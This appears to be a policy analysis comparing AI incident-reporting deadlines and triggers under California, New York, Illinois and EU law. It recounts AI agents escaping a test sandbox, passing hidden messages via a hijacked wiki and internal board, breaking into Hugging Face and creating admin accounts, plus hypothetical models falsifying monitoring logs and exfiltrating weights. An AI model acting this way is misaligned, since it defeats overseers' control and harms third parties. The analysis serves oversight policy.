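LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation. The state therefore has more leverage over a company that hides an incident than over one that reports it on time. The paper also says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, and that Cal OES and the Attorney General will need access to specialized expertise to evaluate the reports.

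That leverage is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the legal minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $1 million about every seventeen and a half hours. The leading developers take in that amount in much less time. The law does not specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation.

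Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model while having almost no revenue. If it concealed an incident, the Attorney General could not fine it under this section.

SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. The Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required developers only to disclose whether they could promptly shut their models down. The enacted law omits even that requirement, so an official who receives an alarming report might have to ask the company whether it can shut the model down. New recommendations from the state, announced in the Governor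 of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include the authority to order a shutdown in an emergency.

Cal OES could also receive fewer reports. It may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead, even if they don't require any report to California.

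How well Cal OES uses the information it does receive will depend on its early choices. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information, or deciding what needs attention first, among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of the paper's writers now works at Cal OES, which suggests that the agency is gaining some of the expertise it needs.

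### How the trigger became so narrow

The definition was much broader in July 2025. Lawmakers narrowed it over the summer, and the committee's September analysis attributes the changes across the bill to opponents' concerns.

| Event | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Any case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Damage from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Damage from a single incident |
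| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a danger threshold that the developer has set | Reportable | Not reportable |

Under the July version, the company that noticed the theft of its weights on February 10 would have had to report it by February 25, months before the attack on the hospital and early enough for the authorities to look for the thieves.

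Unlike the others, the provision in the last row would have applied without any misbehavior by the model or any harm. Wiener accepted it after the committee's staff pointed out that developers already set such thresholds. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The provision would have required a developer to inform the state the first time a model crossed such a threshold. Without it, the law doesn't quite match its preamble, which justifies prompt incident reports by the possibility that dangerous capabilities will emerge.

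Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had asked lawmakers to remove "vague triggers" and to allow more flexible timing for investigations. Their concern about vagueness was reasonable, because a death or an injury is usually easy to establish, whereas two companies might set very different thresholds for a dangerous capability. The company with the more cautious threshold would have to report sooner, so a wider trigger might have encouraged developers to set their thresholds high.

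Supporters of SB 53 emphasized that it would require little of developers. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and its allies called it a "low-burden transparency and reporting regime" with a "tightly defined" set of incidents. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September, wrote that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, and would make it harder for competitors to cut back on safety. A less demanding law was also more likely to pass, and Newsom had already vetoed a stricter one.

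But the sponsors called the bill low-burden in July, when the definition was still broad. So the argument supports a reporting duty but doesn't show that it had to be as narrow as the one lawmakers enacted. LawAI's researchers similarly object that the bar is exceptionally high for a basic, inexpensive reporting requirement, and that governments would presumably want the information before mass harm occurs.

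The trade associations argued that a developer may not know all the facts within fifteen days, and they wanted even more flexibility. In the first days after an incident, the engineers who understand it best are also the ones trying to contain it, and a report they wrote in a hurry might be wrong. This is a good reason not to demand a full analysis within hours, but a weaker reason to delay a first notice, since the law requires only four items and lets the developer amend its report later. A developer could send a few lines on the second day and the details on the fifteenth.

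More reports would not necessarily have led to more action, because Cal OES would have had to sort many minor cases from a few important ones, without the power to intervene in any of them. More reports would also have put more sensitive material in one place. The trade associations warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might try to steal the summaries of internal-use risk that the bill also required. A detailed account of how a model got around its developer's controls carries the same risk.

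## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortened the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. They also count it from a different event than California does.

### How New York settled on seventy-two hours

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, according to the dates in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025). That version already had a 72-hour reporting window, and its trigger was broader than the current law's. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, even if nobody had been hurt, provided that the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties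 or $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected in a memo that the RAISE Act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). In negotiations, she proposed adopting California's text, including its fifteen-day reporting deadline. Lawmakers accepted most of California's wording but kept the seventy-two-hour deadline. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) describes the deadline as one of the most contentious points in the talks.

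Hochul signed the June bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the Legislature pass an agreed rewrite, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article that uses California's narrower trigger.

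The June bill would have taken effect ninety days after signing, in March 2026, but the amendment also moved the start date to January 1, 2027. New York therefore required no incident reports during 2026. This delay of more than nine months was much longer than the twelve days at issue in the dispute over the reporting deadline.

### Discovery, determination and reasonable belief

Hochul's December memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), started the seventy-two hours only when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Under the final text, as in the June bill, the period can also start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. California counts from discovery, which SB 53 doesn't define.

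A company controls when it makes a determination, and can delay one by ordering more tests or waiting for outside lawyers. Reasonable belief depends on what the company knows, so the company can have it before the lawyers finish their analysis.

At the invented company whose internal model falsified its monitoring logs, an engineer noticed the mismatch on March 12, 2027. Suppose the evidence that day was already enough for a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident, but the company took a month instead of a week to reach that conclusion, on April 12.

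| Rule | Count starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from reasonable belief | March 12 | March 15 |
| 15 days from discovery, if that means learning the facts | March 12 | March 27 |
| 72 hours from determination | April 12 | April 15 |
| 15 days from discovery, if that means recognizing the incident as reportable | April 12 | April 27 |

Cutting the window from fifteen days to seventy-two hours brings the report forward by twelve days if the clock starts at the same point. Starting the seventy-two hours at reasonable belief instead of determination brings it forward by thirty-one days, which would cover about ten months of ordinary progress at a speed-up of ten. A three-day limit that ran only from determination would have produced a later report than California's fifteen days counted from the facts.

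A company could plausibly deliberate for a month because the test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves much open to dispute. If the company can decide in an afternoon, the number of hours it has to report matters far more than the event that starts the clock.

New York's wording has a flaw that Illinois avoided. A developer must report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of learning the facts, and the act doesn't specify which deadline governs when the dates differ. Under a literal reading, a company that reported on April 15 met one of the two deadlines. The better reading is probably that the earlier date governs, because a company will almost always have the facts before it makes a determination, and the second starting point would otherwise have no effect. A company facing a penalty of up to $1 million would have reason to argue for the literal reading.

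The reasonable belief standard doesn't fix some of the problems with California's law. It doesn't shorten the time it takes to detect an incident or settle whose knowledge counts as the company's, and neither New York nor Illinois requires a report to include the date the reporting deadline started running.

Starting the count early may also lead developers to report suspicions that turn out to be software bugs, though both states let them amend a report afterward.

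Both states kept California's 24-hour warning for emergencies, which still counts from discovery. Wiley Rein reads New York's act as still requiring the 72-hour report after such a warning. Illinois imposes the two duties separately, without the "subject to" phrase that makes it less clear in California and New York whether both apply.

New York's act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This could matter early in a takeoff, because the act might not cover a model that a company built in California and that only its California staff use. That would be harder to argue if anyone in a New York office used the model. Illinois's incident-reporting section has no such limit.

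### The office in the Department of Financial Services

New York's reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want to lead in AI regulation too.

The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time hire came in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 10 the state opened the portal through which large frontier developers must register by January 1 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The Attorney General, who can sue for penalties, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New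 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Large frontier developers share the office's running costs, so it could grow without competing with other programs for state money. Each developer must name three contacts to receive the state's questions, so an official who gets a worrying report will at least know whom to call.

The main difference from Cal OES is that the office can write rules. California's law gives the agency in charge no broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York State Senate's text authorizes rules to implement the act "as needed" and lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of developers' safety frameworks.

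With that power the office could probably repair several of the gaps in the timing rules.

- It could specify that the earlier of the two starting points governs, and whose knowledge counts as the developer's.
- It could require the date on which the developer first learned the facts.
- It could make follow-up reports compulsory. The act itself only permits an amended report.

It is less certain whether the office could require reports of near misses. The phrase "additional reporting" is broad, and the list that follows is expressly not exhaustive. But lawmakers replaced the wider trigger in the June bill, and a developer could argue in court that the office can't restore it by regulation. The office presumably can't lengthen the seventy-two hours or rewrite the four-part definition, because both are in the statute.

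Adopting a new rule also takes months, because a New York agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comment first, though it can adopt temporary emergency rules faster. In a takeoff lasting a few months, the office would mostly be working with the rules it had at the start.

Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. The examples in the act's rulemaking section cover only reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably need new legislation. The act gives the office no power to order a developer to change a model or stop using it.

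### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the third law in what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set, after California's and New York's.

A developer must report to two bodies within the seventy-two hours, the state Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In California and New York, the report goes first to an agency that may pass it to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General, who can sue the company, receives it from the start, which may speed up enforcement but also make companies more guarded about what they write. The Illinois General Assembly also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

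SB 315's incident reporting duty begins on January 1, 2027, the act's general effective date, because the section on incidents sets no start date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) introduces its list of core requirements, which includes incident reports, with the date January 1, 2028, so a reader could easily conclude that reporting starts then. In the act, the 2028 date applies to the published safety frameworks and the audits.

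Illinois's main addition is an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor that has expertise in frontier model safety and in which the developer has no financial interest. It must give the auditor access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within thirty days of receiving the report.

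The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would not be directly responsible for checking whether the company reported on time. The audit could address reporting only indirectly, by revealing that a developer hadn't monitored its models as its own framework promised. If a takeoff lasted four months, that finding might arrive after the takeoff had ended.

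Illinois also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the state. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. No incident has to have occurred, so the state can learn of a danger before the developer has to report an incident, if an employee is willing to disclose it. New York's act has no equivalent section.

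| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days or 72 hours, counted from | 15 days, discovery | 72 hours, determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Broad rulemaking power in the act | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
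| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First yearly summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

From January 1, 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the shortest deadline. SB 53 will still allow up to fifteen days to report to California, but a company that has already written the report for New York and Illinois gains little by delaying. The two newer laws may therefore lead developers to report to California sooner than SB 53 requires.

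The states could also share reports with each other, within limits. Illinois may send a report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies", which seems to mean its own, and it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may send reports to unspecified "other governmental entities" at its discretion. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have for sharing confidential information between states.

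Like California, both states would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. New York requires developers that do so to send its office a copy of any federal incident report when they file it. Illinois doesn't require a copy, but it will approve a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits.

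## The EU AI Act: two to fifteen days

The European Union began requiring incident reports on the most advanced AI models on August 2, 2025, five months before California did. According to Wei and Heim, only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The EU act covers much smaller harms than the American laws, and it gives regulators far more power over a model after an incident is reported. For the most advanced models, though, the deadlines of two to fifteen days appear only in a voluntary code.

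### Two duties in one act

The act requires incident reports in two places. Both use the term "serious incident", so they are easy to confuse.

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The company that provides the system usually reports to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity.

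Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's counterpart to frontier models. It requires their providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't define "undue delay".

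Article 73 also has more detailed rules than Article 55 about what happens before and after the report. If an organization that uses a high-risk system can't reach the provider, for example because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours, the organization must take over the provider's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider must investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Article 55 doesn't restrict alterations in this way. A frontier developer that finds a dangerous behavior might retrain or replace the model within hours, and in a takeoff it would probably do so often. The AI Office could then be investigating a version that no longer exists.

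One event can fall under both articles. If a hiring tool built on a frontier model illegally rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the tool's maker would report under Article 73 and the model's developer would probably have to report under Article 55. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, not of deaths or injuries.

The Article 73 deadlines do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) expressly leaves out the Article 55 duty.

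### What counts as a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definition in point 49. An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
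- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the EU definition, which has no equivalent of the American threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The AI also doesn't have to act on its own. California's law would probably not cover a $2 billion attack in which a hacker closely directed an AI agent, but the EU definition very likely would, because the agent's work led to serious harm to property.

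The list covers only harms that have already happened. If a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it in time, or if it falsifies its logs and nobody is harmed, the event does not count as a serious incident. The American states would require a report on the falsified logs if the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU definition covers more kinds of harm to the public than theirs but less deception inside a company, which is the kind of warning sign that might come first in a takeoff.

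The wording also fits Article 55 awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. A model is one component of a system, which also includes the software that lets people or other programs use the model. If thieves copy a model's weights from storage, no system has malfunctioned, so it's hard to call the theft a serious incident under the act alone.

### The Code of Practice's four windows

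The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for reporting "without undue delay". They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Event | Code's window | Would the American state laws require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | If a loss of control injures someone, or the damage is catastrophic |
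| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | Weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Death of a person | 10 days | If weight theft or a loss of control caused it |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | For injuries from weight theft or a loss of control, but rarely otherwise |
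| Model deceives its developer, with no further harm | None | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The five-day window is the most useful one for a fast takeoff. The European Commission defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would therefore start the five-day count, even if the copy never did anything. In the earlier example, a company noticed the theft of its weights on February 10, 2027. Its report would be due in the EU on February 15, while California would have had to wait until November 4.

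A developer could argue that a theft that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident, so no reporting deadline applies. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list in Article 3, and the Code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. The opposing argument is probably stronger, because the Code explicitly mentions exfiltration and its commitments are meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Nobody has tested the question publicly.

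The drafters did not explain why companies get more time to report a death than a breach. Perhaps they reasoned that a breach can spread while the company writes its report, and that it may take time to find out whether a model contributed to a death.

The two-day window applies only if the disruption is irreversible. A blackout repaired the same day may not qualify, although a cyberattack that caused it could fall under the five-day window. All four windows also allow for unspecified "exceptional circumstances". The Code has no equivalent of the states' 24-hour warning for an imminent danger to life. A developer that realized an incident was about to kill people would still have days to report it under the Code, though waiting that long might count as undue delay under the act.

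### Suspicion and belief

Under the Code, a developer must report an incident if it establishes a causal relationship between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood".

Suppose attackers destroy the transformers at a European substation on May 3, 2027, and the developer of a frontier model reads about it that day. On May 7 its staff find that several accounts had used the model to study that equipment, and they suspect a connection. On May 21 investigators confirm it. The report is due on May 9 if a reasonable suspicion counts as awareness that the model was involved, or on May 23 if awareness requires confirmation. The earlier date is probably right, since the Code's reference to suspicion would otherwise not make any report due sooner, but the Code could be clearer.

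In New York and Illinois, the deadline also starts running before a company is certain, but the company must reasonably believe that the event meets every part of the definition of a critical safety incident. For deception, that includes the increase in catastrophic risk. In Europe, the harm is usually plain, and the company only has to suspect that its model contributed to it. Suspicion is also ordinarily a lower standard than belief.

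In the substation example, the American laws would probably not require a report if the attackers directed the model closely and damage stayed under $1 billion.

A low standard of proof and the words "directly or indirectly" could bring in many reports unrelated to a takeoff. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people who later died by suicide, and its developer may reasonably suspect a link in some cases. A regulator should hear about these deaths, but the same small office would have to read those reports alongside one about a model that had copied its own weights.

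The Code also addresses detection lag, unlike the American reporting rules. Signatories commit to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to making it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them. This should help a developer learn of harm in the outside world, but it would do little to reveal a model misbehaving quietly on the developer's own computers.

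### What arrives, and when

The initial report must cover seven points:

1. the start and end dates of the incident;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available on how the model was involved;
6. the developer's response;
7. anything the developer recommends that the authorities do.

California requires much less. But the Code's list, like California's, omits the date the deadline runs from, which under the Code is the day the developer became aware of its model's involvement.

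Two more items can come later: an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern the developer has noticed in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Incident reports therefore inform the AI Office of near misses only as background to an incident that caused harm.

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within sixty days of resolving it. The American states leave such updates optional.

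For example, a developer that learned of a serious breach on March 1, 2027 would owe its initial report by March 6 and updates by April 3 and May 1. If it resolved the incident on May 10, the final report would be due by July 9, 130 days after it learned of the breach. The full root cause analysis might not arrive until then. In a takeoff that sped up progress tenfold, the four weeks between updates would contain about nine months of ordinary progress.

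The developer has some control over the last of these dates. An incident counts as resolved, without the AI Office having to agree, once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risk.

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025. It follows the Code's list, and developers can use it to show that they have met the Article 55 duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm act legal compares this principle to EU data protection law, where reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. The AI Act also keeps the reports confidential, so the public will not normally see them.

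### Who has accepted the windows

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security contains the reporting windows. xAI signed only that chapter in 2025. Meta is the most prominent developer that has refused to sign.

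Article 55 still binds Meta, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. A provider that doesn't follow the Code or an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta could in theory propose to report breaches within thirty days and argue that this is not an undue delay. The Commission would probably compare that with the Code's five days. It has said it will trust signatories more, and that other providers should expect more requests for information and more detailed ones.

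The Code isn't law even for the companies that have signed it, which use it to show that they comply with Article 55. A signatory that reported a breach on the eighth day would have broken its commitment, but the Commission would presumably still have to show that the delay was undue before it could fine the company. Missing a deadline the company had accepted would be good evidence that it was.

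The Code allows lighter reporting by small and medium-sized companies. This might matter little today, because the experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to fifteen providers would have systemic-risk duties. But they warned that the act's threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

### Models that never reach the market

The act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company in California could use a new model for its own AI research for months without doing that.

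Two texts offer some support for a wider reading. Recital 115, part of the act's introductory explanation, says that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. The Code's commitment covers incidents throughout the model lifecycle, including development before release. But the Code exists to show compliance with Article 55, so a developer could claim that it has no compliance to show for a model outside the act.

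Lawyers already disagree about whether the act covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. In a takeoff, the question would come up constantly, because the most capable model at any moment would be unreleased. With successors arriving every few weeks, some models might never be released. The American laws are clearer than the EU act on this point because they cover incidents during internal use, though their triggers are narrower.

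### What the AI Office can do after a report

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then it could only engage with companies informally. It now has three main powers.

1. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, with a deadline for the answer. Cal OES can only ask.
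2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists access to the model through technical interfaces and to its source code among the things it can request. Christoph explains that this power is for cases where the information from the company is insufficient, or where the act's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.
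3. It can request measures under Article 93. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing a requested measure or supplying incomplete information. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines directly, whereas California must go to court and can seek at most $1 million per violation.

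The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists no time limits for using these powers. The Commission can demand that a company mitigate a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation if it judges this necessary and appropriate, so in an emergency the most drastic measure may be the fastest. Before either step, it can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

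Enforcement will probably start with dialogue. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in June 2026 that the Commission intended to keep relying on compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers where these were not enough. The unit with those powers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help, and employees of AI companies can now tell the AI Office about possible violations through a secure channel. An employee might do this before the company has decided whether to report.

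The power to withdraw a model covers only its availability on the European market. During a takeoff, a company using an unreleased model to design its successor would have nothing there to withdraw. The Commission might instead demand mitigation measures, or threaten the company's other products and its European revenue. It is unclear whether the act allows this for an internal model, for the same reason that the reporting duty is unclear.

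### The first reports

At least one incident report is publicly known. In the spring of 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received OpenAI's incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

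Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, the date would show whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. It's also unclear which window applied, if any. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the takeover was arguably neither a serious incident nor a serious breach. OpenAI may have filed the report out of caution, or because it read its duty broadly.

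In another case that September, the Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026) presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

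*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. The office's response is the best evidence so far of how it reacts to incidents. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their models' break-ins to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They became public on October 14, about ten weeks after the office gained the power to compel an answer. Nobody has announced a fine or a restriction on any model. That pace is reasonable for investigating incidents that are over, but far too slow to stop one still under way.

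## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test

The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted some of the AI Office's questions, took place over three days in July 2026. OpenAI took another week to learn that its models were responsible. It has since published a technical report that gives the times of the main events to the minute, making this the best-documented incident of its kind. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that models under test broke into other organizations' systems. Nobody has said publicly that any of these incidents triggered a reporting deadline in California, the only state with one in force.

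### How OpenAI found out

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

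The break-ins involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already commercially available, though the version under test had fewer safeguards. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used.

No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Some left the test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, according to California's later complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems and copied private source code. Hugging Face found that they had also reached five customer datasets.

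| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff begin shutting down the test |
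| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to the Hugging Face attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The alert on July 19 was about agents in later test runs that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of them after the break-in.

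It's unclear when OpenAI would have made the connection if the agents had behaved on July 19. Hugging Face might have made it first, since its investigation had turned up an OpenAI address. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help.

The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began shutting the test down at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents widened their access to OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. That response was fast compared with a legal deadline measured in days, but at Hugging Face the agents had taken less than thirteen hours to go from running their first command on a single machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

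### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble on three occasions before the attack.

1. **Around May 26.** Agents had been leaving notes for one another in an internal system since May 12, and by May 26 some had found a way onto the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any response.
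2. **June 27.** A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator rights on the internal system the day before.
3. **July 5.** Heavy use by the agents had crashed the system late the night before. Responders found that agents had taken it over, so they took it offline, and the next day they told the maker of the software about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet six minutes into July 8.

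OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It attributes the break-in to a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances. California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The timeline mostly supports the complaint, because agents had already escaped once and OpenAI's staff knew it. But breaking into another company is a large step beyond forbidden internet access, and staff may reasonably have treated the early cases as ordinary network problems.

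The warnings also make it harder to say when OpenAI discovered the incident. The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered each event. The seventy-two-hour column also assumes that New York's and Illinois's laws had taken effect, which they had not.

| Date counted as discovery | What staff knew | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | May 29 | June 10 |
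| June 27 | Suspicious network activity came from the test | June 30 | July 12 |
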